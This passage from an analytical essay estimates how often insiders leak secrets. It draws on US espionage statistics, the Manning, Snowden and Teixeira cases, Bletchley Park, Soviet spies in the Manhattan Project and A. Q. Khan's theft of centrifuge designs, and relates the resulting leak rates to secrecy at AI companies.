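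The average also obscures a large difference between clearance levels. About 70% of the cleared offenders in Herbig's latest group held Top Secret clearances or higher, compared with only about 43% of people with access to classified information in 2016. People with these clearances were therefore about three times as likely as holders of lower clearances to appear in the database. Perhaps they had more worth selling, or perhaps investigators watched them more closely. Either way, most clearance holders are a poor guide to a weapons or AI project, because many of them handle little that a foreign government would pay for.

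Another count roughly agrees with Herbig's, but the two are not fully independent, because the same research center did both studies from public sources and many of the cases must be the same. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) examined 83 people who had taken Defense Department material without permission, were arrested after November 1985, and had been convicted by the end of 2017. At least 53 held clearances when they began, or about 1.7 for each year of the study. Dividing that rate by the department's 3.8 million cleared employees and contractors in 2015 (Federation of American Scientists [FAS], 2015) gives a p of 4.4 × 10⁻⁷.

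Nowrasteh (2021), in *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, used a broader definition and counted 1,485 spies on American soil from 1990 to 2019, more than twenty times Herbig's number for a similar period. He included foreigners, thefts from companies and illegal arms exports. The arms exports made up about two-thirds of the offenses against the government. His rates, one in 13.1 million a year for native-born Americans and one in 2.2 million for the foreign-born, are for everyone living in the country, so they don't measure how often people with access to secrets leak them.

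### Did leaks rise with numbers?

The surge in spying in the 1980s is much more likely to reflect a change in p, the rate per cleared person, than the number of people cleared. Five people with clearances began spying in each year of that decade, against 1.4 a year afterward. At the later rate, it would have taken about 14 million cleared Americans to produce that many spies, nearly three times the highest official count. Many of the decade's offenders were young enlisted men who offered secrets to the Soviet Union for money, often clumsily. The FBI was known to watch the Soviet embassy, and 39% of the decade's offenders were caught before they had passed anything. Counting only those who succeeded, the rate was still 4.5 a year in the 1980s, against about 1.8 a year in each of the other two periods.

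The government later cut the number of cleared people by a fifth in three years, which served as a rough experiment. The Project On Government Oversight's *Government Security Clearances Continue to Drop, Backlogs Remain* traces the cuts to Snowden's disclosures and a mass shooting at the Washington Navy Yard by a contractor with a clearance, both in 2013. It notes that the same company had screened both men, and that a lawsuit accused the company of submitting thousands of incomplete or improperly reviewed background checks. The company settled for $30 million without admitting fault.

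The experiment provides little evidence for or against a link between the number of people cleared and leaks. It mostly removed people who weren't seeing secrets. In fiscal 2016, 85% of the reduction came from people who were eligible but not in access, while the number in access fell by less than 1%. Identified spies are also very rare. If the government had taken access away from one in five people, and the number of spies had fallen by a fifth as a result, there would have been one fewer spy every three and a half years. By the usual statistical standard, it would take more than a century of records on each side of the cut to tell this from chance.

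### Need to share

Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, several agencies held information about parts of the plot but did not put it together. In 2004 the commission that investigated the attacks urged the government to replace a culture of "need to know" with one of "need to share". After the attacks, agencies moved reports onto common networks. The State Department made many of its embassies' cables accessible through SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for information up to the Secret level, which roughly half a million people could log in to.

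Matthew Diaz, a Navy lawyer at the Guantanamo Bay detention camp, used that network in January 2005 to print the names of all 551 detainees. He believed the government was unlawfully withholding the names from defense lawyers. He cut the printout into 39 small sheets and mailed them to a legal rights group inside a valentine card.

Five years later Chelsea Manning, a 22-year-old Army intelligence analyst at a base east of Baghdad, took more than 700,000 documents, including diplomatic cables and field reports from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. She copied them from classified computers onto discs disguised as music CDs and sent them to WikiLeaks, which published a large part of them. Herbig blames lax supervision at the base, where Manning could install forbidden software and carry discs in and out of a secure room. She had also shown signs of serious distress for months, but the Army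 was short of analysts. Afterward the State Department withdrew its cables from the network, the Pentagon restricted copying to removable discs, and a 2011 executive order led agencies to set up programs to watch for insider threats.

The new programs didn't stop Snowden in 2013. He had worked as a systems administrator for the National Security Agency in Hawaii, and administrators can reach files unrelated to their own work. The House Intelligence Committee later said he took 1.5 million documents, though he and his supporters dispute the figure, and he gave journalists far fewer. The agency responded by requiring two people for some sensitive tasks. Its director also announced a plan to replace about 90% of its roughly 1,000 system administrators with automation, which suggests the agency thought the number of people with access affects the risk of leaks, at least among people with that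 much access.

Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old who maintained computer networks for the Massachusetts Air National Guard, had a Top Secret clearance because the systems he worked on carried Top Secret material. In 2022 he began copying out intelligence reports, and later photographing them, to impress friends on the chat service Discord. By April 2023 the photographs had spread across the internet. His superiors had seen him taking notes on intelligence and told him to stop, but they left his access in place. The Air Force disciplined 15 people, and the Pentagon ordered closer tracking of Top Secret papers and better detection of phones and other devices in secure rooms.

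### Numbers against ease of copying

By 2010, many more people could open the cables. Separately, each of them had become able to take the whole archive.

A leak rate that poses little risk to a project of a few thousand people can make a leak likely on a much larger network. If half a million people can open an archive for nine years, and each leaks at the spy rate of 3.6 × 10⁻⁷, the chance of at least one leak is about 80%. If only 5,000 diplomats and analysts can open it, the chance is about 1.6%. These figures are rough, since Diaz and Manning are themselves among the 37 people behind that rate, but leaving them out only lowers the 80% to 78%.

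The number of leakers does little to explain the size of the loss, however. Diaz and Manning had access to the same network, but he took one list and she took hundreds of thousands of documents. Daniel Ellsberg spent many nights at a photocopier in 1969 copying the Pentagon Papers, which ran to about 7,000 pages. Brian Regan, whom the FBI arrested in 2001, carried out 20,000 pages in a gym bag over many trips. Harold Martin, an intelligence contractor, was accused of taking 50 terabytes over two decades, part of it on paper. Of the three people who caused the best-known leaks after 2001, only Manning is among Herbig's 209. Herbig left out Snowden because he had not stood trial, and Teixeira's case came later. Each of the three counts for no more in a calculation of p than an enlisted man caught on his first visit to an embassy.

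People still take secrets out without sending them electronically, despite the move to computers. Jaros and colleagues knew how the material left in 45 of their 83 cases, and the person used email or fax in only ten of them. Seventeen carried it out in something like a briefcase or gym bag, seven hid it under their clothes, and ten memorized it. Where the level of both the material and the person's clearance was known, no one had taken material above their clearance, which suggests that limiting what each person may see also limits what an insider can take. Those limits matter much less for an administrator like Snowden.

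Secrets shared with a short list of readers can also leak. On June 11, 2009, the CIA released a Top Secret analysis of North Korea to 95 named analysts, and a Fox News reporter published its main points online the same day. Stephen Kim, one of the 95, later pleaded guilty. The short list helped investigators find him, and they matched his phone calls, emails and door-badge records to the reporter's movements. After the 2012 leak about a foiled bomb plot in Yemen, by contrast, the FBI interviewed 550 people over a year without identifying the source, and found him only after obtaining the phone records of Associated Press journalists. If larger groups make leakers harder to trace, they may also make people more willing to leak. Then p would rise with N, and the simple formula would understate the risk of giving more people access.

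### Secrets that thousands kept

Very large groups have kept some secrets for decades. About 10,000 people were working at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking center, or its outstations by 1945. Most of the British public learned that the Allies had read German ciphers only in 1974, when a former intelligence officer, F. W. Winterbotham, published *The Ultra Secret*. That was 29 years after the war, or about 290,000 person-years if everyone survived. At Grimes's highest rate, the chance of so many people keeping a secret that long is effectively zero, so that rate can't have applied to Bletchley's veterans. The chance is about 30% at his lowest rate and 90% at the spy rate, so their silence is consistent with either.

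But people who tell the public nothing may still leak to a rival. John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley in 1942 and 1943, smuggled out German messages and gave them to the Soviet Union. One known spy in perhaps 30,000 person-years of wartime work is a rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁵, nearly a hundred times the rate for American clearance holders. A rate based on one case is very rough, but it is a reason for caution about taking p from a population that is mostly of little interest to spies, since Soviet intelligence sought sources at places like Bletchley and Los Alamos. Cairncross did not confess until 1964, so a leak rate calculated for Bletchley in the two decades before then would have been zero.

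American spy satellites have a similar history. The first successful series, Corona, photographed the Soviet Union from 1960 to 1972 with the help of many contractors. The government did not admit until 1992 that the agency in charge of the satellites existed, and it released the pictures in 1995. The Soviets knew much sooner. Christopher Boyce, a clerk at a company that worked on satellites, passed secrets to the Soviet embassy in Mexico City through his friend Andrew Lee, who appears in Herbig's database as an accomplice without a clearance. In 1978 William Kampiles, a former CIA employee, sold the Soviets the manual for the newest American photographic satellite for $3,000.

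### How long secrets last now

Peter Swire, a law professor who served on the panel that reviewed American surveillance after the Snowden leaks, thinks such long silences are coming to an end. The title of his 2015 paper, *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets*, borrows the term for the time it takes half of a radioactive substance to decay. Computers make it easy to copy and publish whole archives, the technicians who run them often distrust official secrecy, and people online can combine clues that no one person could gather alone. He concludes that intelligence agencies should plan for programs to become public within years, and should ask beforehand how each would look on the front page of a newspaper.

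Swire doesn't measure a half-life, but the leak formula gives one of about 0.69/(Np) years. At the spy rate, that is about 1,900 years for a thousand people and less than four years for half a million. Wider access alone could therefore produce much of the decline Swire describes, even if people are no more inclined to leak than they were. There is also some evidence that their inclinations have changed. None of Herbig's offenders from before 1990 gave information to the American public, while seven of the later ones did. But the Obama administration prosecuted roughly a dozen leakers, more than all its predecessors since 1945 combined, so more cases would have reached her database even if leaking had stayed the same.

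Industrial secrets leak far faster. For *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), the economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms. On average, rivals knew of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and had detailed information about how it worked within about a year of its development. Manufacturing processes generally stayed secret longer than products, which customers can buy and take apart. Information also spread through employees who changed jobs, suppliers, and conversations between engineers.

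Much of this diffusion is lawful, so Mansfield's figures are not leak rates in the same sense as Herbig's. Even so, if a team of 100 people has an even chance of losing its secret within a year, the implied annual probability p that any one member leaks it is 0.7%, about 20,000 times the rate for convicted American spies. Companies that develop AI resemble Mansfield's firms in that their staff can resign and join a competitor, and few of them risk prison for talking about their work. The clearance data greatly understate the risk for such a company, and would be a fair guide only if it adopted vetting and legal penalties similar to those that cleared people face.

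## Soviet espionage inside the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was the wartime effort by the United States, Britain and Canada to build an atomic bomb. Well over 100,000 people worked on it, and unlike most work that requires an American clearance, it produced secrets that a great power badly wanted. Historians also know more about its spies than they could learn from ordinary spy statistics, because American codebreakers later read some of the cables Soviet intelligence had sent home during the war, and some Soviet files became public in the 1990s. Their count can therefore include spies whom no court convicted.

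### Who knew what

The Army took over the bomb program in 1942, and its contractors' workforce peaked within 22 months at 125,310 people, according to the history blog Restricted Data (2013). Because workers came and went, the total number employed was much higher. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *More About Our Profiles* puts it at around half a million, or about one American in 250.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted each worker to know only what the job required. Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which had about 75,000 residents by 1945, separated U-235, the rare form of uranium that can fuel a bomb. Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium, the other possible fuel. Few people at either site knew what the product was for. Bill Wilcox told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that when he asked at his job interview what he would be doing at Oak Ridge, the answer was "Secret! Secret,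 secret, secret!" Every worker, down to the construction crews, signed a pledge of silence.

*Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report by Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, puts the wartime atomic workforce of all three countries at about 200,000 people. The committee thought only a few hundred of them knew enough to give the Soviet Union "sweeping data of vital significance". The others lacked access, and most also lacked the training to understand and pass on what mattered.

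Many of those few hundred worked at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists designed the bomb. Groves first planned to run the place as a military laboratory with the scientists in uniform, but he backed down when the scientists whom its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, was trying to recruit objected. Oppenheimer insisted that people inside had to talk freely, because the parts of a bomb depend on one another and a chemist or an explosives expert who knew nothing of the physics might solve the wrong problem. In return, he accepted strict controls on contact with the outside.

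The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes the rules Oppenheimer had settled by June 1943. Anyone whose work would benefit from a document could read it. Group leaders could share specific information with their staff, and division leaders could recommend wider access for anyone with a clearance. Nobody regulated conversation. The laboratory held a weekly colloquium on its progress. Groves complained that the colloquium covered too much of the whole project, and he and Oppenheimer agreed to admit scientists but not technicians. Groves still forbade talk of engineering details at other sites and of production schedules, which Los Alamos badly needed to know.

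Security was much tighter at the perimeter than inside. Military police guarded two rings of fence, censors read the mail, and until late 1944 residents could leave the area only in an emergency. Inside, scientists forgot to lock things up, and night patrols collected about 30 loose documents a week.

### Four spies at Los Alamos

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and Communist who had fled to Britain in 1933, did by far the most damage. According to the Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), he first offered to help Soviet intelligence in late 1941, and he then passed on what he learned of British atomic research. In late 1943 Britain sent him to the United States with the British Mission, the group of scientists it lent to the project. In 1944 he worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, a method of enriching uranium by pumping it as a gas through porous barriers.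 He was one of three Britons with access to all of that work. That August he moved to the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos.

Klaus Fuchs's move to Los Alamos cut him off for months from his Soviet courier, a Philadelphia chemist named Harry Gold, because neither man knew how to reach the other. They made contact again through Fuchs's sister. In 1945 Fuchs drove into Santa Fe and gave Gold plans for the plutonium bomb, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Manhattan Project Spies*. After returning to England in 1946, he kept spying from Harwell, the British atomic laboratory. Venona, the American project to decode Soviet cables, led investigators to him in August 1949. He confessed in January 1950 and served nine years of a 14-year sentence.

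Theodore Hall, an American physicist who graduated from Harvard at 18, was the youngest scientist at Los Alamos. While on leave in New York in the autumn of 1944, he volunteered to help Soviet intelligence. He then supplied information on implosion, the technique of squeezing plutonium with explosives until it detonates. In August 1945 his courier, Lona Cohen, got his papers past a search of train passengers by hiding them in a box of tissues, which the police held while she looked for her ticket. The FBI identified Hall from a decoded cable around 1950, but he admitted nothing and the government would not reveal in court that it could read Soviet messages, so he never stood trial. After the cables became public in 1995, he wrote that "an American monopoly was dangerous and should be prevented", in a statement reprinted in Smithsonian magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*. He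 added that other scientists had thought the same. The unilateralist's curse predicts leaks like this one, in which many people share a view and only the most confident acts on it.

David Greenglass was an Army sergeant who had joined the Young Communist League at 16. The Army posted him to Los Alamos in the summer of 1944 because it needed machinists. He made molds for the explosive lenses that drive an implosion, but he did not know they were for a bomb until his wife Ruth told him. She had heard it from his brother-in-law Julius Rosenberg, an engineer who ran a ring of industrial spies and had learned about the project from Soviet intelligence. Greenglass passed on sketches, a description of the bomb and a list of people at the laboratory who might be willing to spy. When a Soviet officer asked him for a formula used in designing the lenses, he could not supply it.

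The Soviets usually kept their sources apart, but once they told Gold to collect from both Fuchs and Greenglass on a single trip. In 1950 Fuchs's description of his courier led the FBI to Gold, who confessed and exposed Greenglass as well. Greenglass pleaded guilty and testified against the Rosenbergs, whom the government executed in 1953.

The public did not hear of Oscar Seborer until 2019, when the historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes found his story in FBI files. He was a New Yorker whom the Army had trained in electrical engineering. It sent him to Oak Ridge and then, in December 1944, to the Los Alamos group that built the firing circuits for the implosion bomb. An informant named him to the FBI in 1955, but he had already moved to the Soviet Union, where he died in 2015. Exactly what he handed over is unknown. A *New York Times* article suggested that he probably knew more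 than the other three known Los Alamos spies. Carr, the Los Alamos historian, disputes this in *The Story of Oscar Seborer, Atomic Spy* (2020), citing laboratory records that indicate Seborer was a technician with a limited view of the project. He and his colleague Ellen McGehee maintain in *The fourth atomic spy* (2021) that Fuchs's information was almost certainly the most useful.

### Sources elsewhere

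George Koval was born in the United States to Communist parents who took the family to Siberia in the early 1930s. He earned an engineering degree in Moscow, joined Soviet military intelligence, the GRU, and returned to America under his own name. Haynes recounts what followed in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (2017). The Army drafted Koval, noticed his high scores on technical tests, and happened to assign him to the Manhattan Project, where he worked on radiation safety at Oak Ridge and then in Ohio. He left for Moscow in the 1940s, and the FBI learned only years later that he had been a spy. Very little has come out of the GRU's archives, so it is hard to establish what he passed on.

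Allan Nunn May, a British physicist, worked in the Anglo-Canadian laboratory in Montreal and visited the project's Chicago laboratory several times in 1944. Soviet officers in Ottawa, who knew that he was a Communist and a senior scientist, approached him, whereas Fuchs and Hall had volunteered. In 1945 he gave them a written report and samples of U-235 and U-233. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy, defected that autumn with papers that exposed May, who confessed and received a ten-year sentence.

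Accounts differ on whether Bruno Pontecorvo spied for the Soviet Union before he fled there with his family in September 1950. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy conceded that he might have betrayed nothing before then, but ranked him second to Fuchs because the Soviets now had access to whatever he knew. A later Department of Energy account treats him as an active spy from 1943. Pontecorvo always denied spying.

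Other sources were more peripheral to the project. Clarence Hiskey, a chemist at Columbia University and later in Chicago, met a GRU officer while the FBI was watching. In response, the Army activated his reserve commission and sent him to rural Canada for the rest of the war. Russell McNutt, an engineer with the contractor that designed the gaseous diffusion plant, refused his Soviet handlers' request to move to Oak Ridge because he had invested in a summer resort in upstate New York.

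Moscow's earliest information came from Britain. In September 1941, almost a year before the Army set up the Manhattan Project, Soviet intelligence heard of plans for a uranium bomb, probably from John Cairncross, private secretary to Lord Hankey, the minister whose office received the British scientists' findings. The diplomat Donald Maclean sent a similar report at about the same time.

| Source | How he gained access | First leak and discovery | How firm the case is |
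|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | British Mission | 1941, 1949 | Confessed and convicted |
| Hall | Recruited from Harvard | 1944, about 1950 | Decoded cables and a late near-admission; no trial |
| Greenglass | Army posting | 1944, 1950 | Pleaded guilty |
| Seborer | Army posting | By 1946, 1955 | FBI files; no trial |
| Koval | Army posting | During the war, years later | Historians agree; no trial |
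| May | British scientist in Canada | 1945, 1945 | Confessed and convicted |
| Cairncross | British civil service | 1941, 1951 | Soviet files name him; he denied the atomic part |
| Hiskey | University laboratory | By 1943, during the war | Surveillance; no espionage conviction |
| McNutt | Contractor | 1944, long after the war | Historians' account; no trial |
| Pontecorvo | British scientist in Canada | Perhaps 1943, fled 1950 | Suspected; he denied it |

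Courts convicted only three of these ten, so a count based on convictions would have missed most of them. Other sources may never have been identified. Decoded cables mention a physicist called MAR, whom the project moved to Hanford in 1943, and a source called QUANTUM, who supplied data on gaseous diffusion and then disappeared from the record. In 1944 a stranger left a package of secret papers at the Soviet consulate in New York, and even the Soviets never found out who he was. American officials were overconfident about what they had found. In August 1950 AFSA, the American military's codebreaking agency, reported that the FBI had identified and arrested all the major figures in the ring (AFSA 1950). At the time, Hall was still free and studying in Chicago, and investigators did not know about Seborer.

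### Would an all-American project have been safer?

Fuchs joined the project after Britain assured the Army in writing that he, May and Pontecorvo were trustworthy. The Army did not ask what evidence supported this assurance, because the United Kingdom was a sovereign state. British officials had known since 1941 that Gestapo reports named Fuchs as a Communist, but they had no way to check the charge. People who object to multinational AI projects worry about having to rely on another country's vetting in this way.

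One of the 19 members of the British Mission at Los Alamos was a spy, as were three of the thousands of Americans there. The British proportion is much higher, but a single case could easily be chance, and the Americans included cooks, guards and children. It is fairer to compare the British Mission with the American scientists, at least one of whom also spied.

Excluding Britain would have reduced the loss but not prevented a leak, because the Soviet Union would still have had Hall, Greenglass and Seborer inside the laboratory. Only Fuchs, who came with the British mission, could supply detailed figures on both the bomb and the enrichment process, and the others mostly confirmed or supplemented his information. Haynes notes that the Soviets valued this confirmation, since a lone source might be exaggerating or working for the Americans. The Soviets could not test a bomb design until they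 had made plutonium, which took years.

If Fuchs had been kept out of America, he would have stayed in the British atomic program, which he had been betraying since 1941. Moscow also did not need British spies to learn that the Americans were interested in an atomic bomb. Late in 1941, a physicist at Columbia mentioned to a friend that the Nobel laureate Harold Urey was going to London to consult about an enormously powerful explosive. The friend, a Communist doctor, told Soviet intelligence.

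Leaving Britain out would also have delayed the bomb. British researchers were ahead in 1940 and 1941 and had calculated how much enriched uranium a weapon would need. In 1951 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy reported that American scientists almost unanimously believed they could not have finished in time without their British and Canadian colleagues. The delay would have given the project's remaining spies more years to work.

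Critics who blame large numbers for the leaks have a stronger case against the growth of the American staff. All four Los Alamos spies arrived in 1944, when the town was growing fast, rather than with the founding staff of 1943. Greenglass, Seborer and Koval came through the Army, which posted technically trained soldiers wherever the project needed them. All three were Americans whom American officials had vetted badly. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy blames much of this on urgency, since the project had to hire tens of thousands of people before anyone could check them properly.

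Holding Los Alamos at its 1943 size would have kept all four spies out. It might also have meant no plutonium bomb, because the laboratory hired many of its new people to make implosion work. Seborer's group joined the difficult work on detonators late in 1944, and the director of the first atomic test asked for him back as "extremely valuable". The earlier absence of spies is also weak evidence that the smaller laboratory was better at keeping them out, because at the leak rate Los Alamos later showed, a town of that size would have had fewer than one spy on average.

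### A leak rate for Los Alamos

No public count of cleared staff at Los Alamos exists, so the calculation starts from the town's whole population. *Manhattan District History* (Truslow, 1973) gives a population of about 1,500 in January 1943, 5,675 at the end of 1944 and an estimated 8,200 in 1945. If growth was steady between those dates, residents spent about 14,000 person-years there from 1943 through 1945.

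| Spies counted | Divided by | p | Roughly one a year in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass, Seborer | 14,000 person-years, the whole town | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 3,500 people |
| Fuchs and Greenglass, the two convicted | 14,000 person-years, the whole town | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 7,000 people |
| Fuchs, Hall, May | 900 person-years, the few hundred who knew most | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 300 people |

The last row assumes that "a few hundred" means 300 people across all the sites for three years. The rate in the first row is more useful. It is about 800 times the rate for Americans with clearances between 1990 and 2015, and slightly above the highest of Grimes's three estimates. At that rate, a secret shared by 1,000 people has a 25% chance of leaking within a year and a 94% chance within ten.

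With only four cases, chance alone could put the true rate anywhere from about a quarter of this figure to two and a half times it, but even the bottom of that range is some 200 times the general rate. Counting residents instead of workers makes the estimate too low, and it would double if only half of the residents worked in the laboratory. Leaving out the two spies whom only cables and informants exposed halves the rate, so better detection explains little of the gap with the general rate.

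The spies' political beliefs explain much more. Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass were Communists before they saw anything secret. Money mattered little, except perhaps to Greenglass, who took $850 for his information. If one Los Alamos resident in 50 had been equally committed, and nobody else would have spied, each of those few would have had a more than 1% chance each year of becoming a spy. The town's average rate would then be far too low for them and too high for everyone else.

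The project's leaders had reasons to avoid screening scientists for their political views. Many American physicists had belonged to the Communist Party before the war, and the screeners could be clumsy. In February 1942 the Navy refused a clearance to Arthur Compton, one of the main scientists working on fission, because he had signed some petitions. Alex Wellerstein, in *Documents from Restricted Data*, describes how Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, overruled the Navy. Bush thought a suspect scientist was safer inside the project, under oath and observation, than outside it and free to speculate. If a bomb came within reach, he wrote, it might be wise to take in "practically every physicist in the country". He was proposing to widen access to reduce leaks, the reverse of the usual argument. His reasoning holds for people who might otherwise talk carelessly, but being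 inside the project is what made it possible for Fuchs and Hall to spy.

The wartime alliance also raised the rate of leaks to the Soviet Union. The Soviets were fighting Germany on the same side as the Americans, so a Communist could tell himself that he was helping an ally. American counterintelligence ranked the Soviets fourth, behind Germany, Japan and Italy. Germany also wanted a bomb and tried to build a spy network in the United States, yet no German or Japanese spy is known to have entered the project. The same workforce, under the same rules, leaked a great deal to the Soviet Union and almost nothing to Germany or Japan, so the number of people with access can explain little of the difference. Germany had few sympathizers among the scientists, many of whom had fled from it, and the FBI controlled the radio station that German agents in America used to report home.

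The Soviets wanted the secret of the atomic bomb more than almost any other. Early in the war, Moscow gave its New York station a list of leading American scientists to recruit. For several years every approach failed. Oppenheimer rebuffed repeated attempts by two Soviet services to recruit him. The Soviets succeeded with volunteers and the relative of an existing agent, much as in the later American records.

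### What compartmentalization achieved

Careless leaks were routine. The project's security officers handled more than 1,500 cases of information reaching unauthorized people, along with about 100 suspected cases of espionage and 200 of sabotage, according to the official history quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*. They also acted on over 1,200 breaches of the rules for handling documents. Most offenders received a reprimand and a warning about the Espionage Act. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South alarmed the officers with sermons comparing the energy in uranium 235 with the power of God. The officers traced the idea to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

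If the 1,500 cases fell within two years, among roughly 100,000 workers, there were about two leaks a day. Each worker had about a 0.75% chance a year of letting something slip, some 25 times the rate of spying at Los Alamos. A project of that size was bound to leak in this broad sense. Yet German physicists learned little more than rumors that Britain or the United States was working on a bomb. A single leak usually revealed little, because most people who talked knew only a fragment.

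Limits on knowledge thus greatly reduced the risk of leaks from the 100,000 or so workers at Oak Ridge and Hanford. The population of Los Alamos never exceeded about a fifteenth of the project's peak workforce, but it included four of the known spies, and the separate pieces of the project came together there. Stricter rules on access would not have stopped Fuchs, because his own work required most of what he gave away. The colloquium rule excluded Greenglass and Seborer, who were technicians, but admitted Fuchs and Hall. Greenglass later testified that he still learned things well beyond his own job.

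Counterintelligence officers also stopped several leaks early, mostly by removing people without waiting for proof. At Berkeley, Joseph Weinberg, a physicist working for Oppenheimer, lost his place on the project after he offered notes on it to a Communist organizer whose house the FBI had bugged. Secrecy sometimes hampered these efforts. The Army did not tell the FBI about the project, and the bureau took a couple of years to find out about it. When the chemist Martin Kamen had lunch with a Soviet officer in San Francisco, Army and FBI surveillance teams met in the restaurant doorway. The project fired Kamen, who said that he and the officer had talked only about nuclear medicine.

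Outsiders could infer the project's existence or purpose, sometimes from the silence around it. In April 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov wrote to Stalin after noticing that British and American scientists had stopped publishing on fission. Early in 1945 seven visiting Indian scientists asked to tour the uranium plant in Tennessee. When security officers demanded an explanation, the scientists said they had worked out the plant's purpose themselves. Compartmentalization can't prevent this kind of diffusion, because no insider has disclosed anything.

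### The break with Britain

The partnership with Britain rested on the Quebec Agreement, which Roosevelt and Churchill signed in August 1943. It gave each government a say over disclosures to anyone else. In August 1945, when Washington debated publishing an official account of the project, members of the British delegation were more cautious about secrecy than the Americans. They strongly resisted the idea, and the Americans needed their consent.

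Congress ended the partnership with the Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on August 1, 1946. It barred Americans from sharing restricted atomic data with any foreign country, including Britain. Gouzenko's revelations and May's arrest became public while Congress was debating the bill, which helped those who wanted tight secrecy. Fuchs's spying can't have been a reason for the Act, because nobody suspected him for another three years. He had left Los Alamos that June, before the Act passed, with knowledge of both the bomb and early ideas for a hydrogen bomb.

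In 1951 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy claimed that American defenses had held since mid-1946, as far as anyone knew, and contrasted this with the breaches in Britain. The claim was premature. Donald Maclean, a Soviet agent, had served in 1947 and 1948 as a British liaison with the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that took over from the Army, despite a US ban on sharing nuclear information with Britain. He fled to Moscow a month after the committee's report came out.

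The ban did not keep the bomb from Britain either. British scientists had helped design the American weapon and remembered how, and in January 1947 the government decided to build its own. The two countries resumed limited exchanges on less sensitive subjects in 1948 and were discussing a much fuller partnership by late 1949, but the talks collapsed after British police arrested Fuchs in February 1950. Britain tested a bomb in October 1952 without renewed American help. By then the Soviet Union had had one for three years. By most estimates, espionage had sped up the Soviet bomb by at least a year.

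Full cooperation resumed only in July 1958, after the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite and Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb. Congress amended the law to let the United States share weapon designs, but only with allies that had made "substantial progress" in developing their own atomic weapons, which in practice meant Britain alone.

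## Leaks through partner countries and suppliers in nuclear technology

States that develop a technology together rely on each other's assurances about the people involved. The United States accepted Britain's assurance about Klaus Fuchs, who was spying for the Soviet Union. Each partner brings laboratories and companies, the companies hire subcontractors, and each government checks only the people on its own territory. Someone can therefore gain access through an organization that the other partners have barely heard of, as the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan did in the Netherlands in the 1970s. The designs he took helped Pakistan build nuclear weapons, and versions of them later reached Iran, Libya and North Korea.

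Khan took designs for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at roughly the speed of sound. The heavier atoms drift outward, leaving slightly more U-235 in the gas near the center. Engineers pass that gas through many machines to enrich it further. A plant that makes fuel for power stations this way can also make uranium for bombs. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, call making bomb material the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon.

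### A translator at Almelo

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to develop centrifuges together in the 1970 Treaty of Almelo. A committee of officials from the three governments met about four times a year to supervise their joint company, Urenco. Norman Lamont, a junior British energy minister, explained the security rules to the House of Commons (Hansard, 1979). The three governments had agreed on minimum standards, but each was responsible for applying them at home. A citizen of any other country could see confidential information only if the joint committee expressly agreed.

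In 1972 an Amsterdam engineering firm called FDO hired Khan, who had studied in Delft and Leuven. FDO developed centrifuge technology for Ultra Centrifuge Nederland, the Dutch industrial partner, so two companies stood between Khan and the committee that was supposed to approve him, and nobody asked the committee. FDO then briefly lent him to the Almelo plant as a translator. The need-to-know rule gives little protection in such a case because a translator has to read the whole document.

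Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, was surprised to find a foreign colleague handling material that Veerman could work with only after a security investigation.

How much Khan took is still uncertain. In its 1980 report to parliament, the Dutch government said it could not conclusively establish that he had deliberately taken secrets. In 2005 the radio program Argos obtained the secret 1979 original of that report. According to Kernenergie in Nederland (2005), an online archive of Dutch nuclear history, the original showed that Khan had had access to the 4-M, then a very advanced centrifuge, which parliament's version did not mention. The ministries published the original that December. Khan probably also took the designs of three other machines, the CNOR, SNOR and G-2, according to the Dutch campaign group Stop Wapenhandel.

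The CNOR, SNOR and 4-M designs were Dutch, and Khan could have copied them at FDO even if the Netherlands had never had a partner. He had access to the German G-2 only because the partners pooled their work, so West Germany lost a design through a Dutch subcontractor that it had not vetted. Sharing between the three states therefore increased what one insider could take, but added little to the chance that the Netherlands would employ such an insider.

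### Warnings that stayed in one country

Veerman tried to raise the alarm several times. *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (Ministerie van BZK, 2021), the Dutch interior ministry's inquiry into how the state had treated him, reconstructs the sequence from surviving records. In mid-1975 Khan asked him to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. Veerman telephoned FDO's parent company anonymously twice that year and told a director's secretary that he suspected a foreign colleague. It is unclear whether he gave Khan's name. In 1976 he raised the matter with his manager during a car journey, but only in general terms because he knew that the manager and Khan got on well. He did not give the directors a specific account until September 1976, about nine months after Khan had left, with an officer of the Dutch security service in the room.

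The records conflict on when Veerman first warned his superiors at FDO about Khan. He told the police in 1980 that he had done so while Khan still worked there, but the government's working group had concluded in 1979 that his first warning came in September 1976, after Khan had left. If Veerman was right, FDO could have stopped the leak while it was happening.

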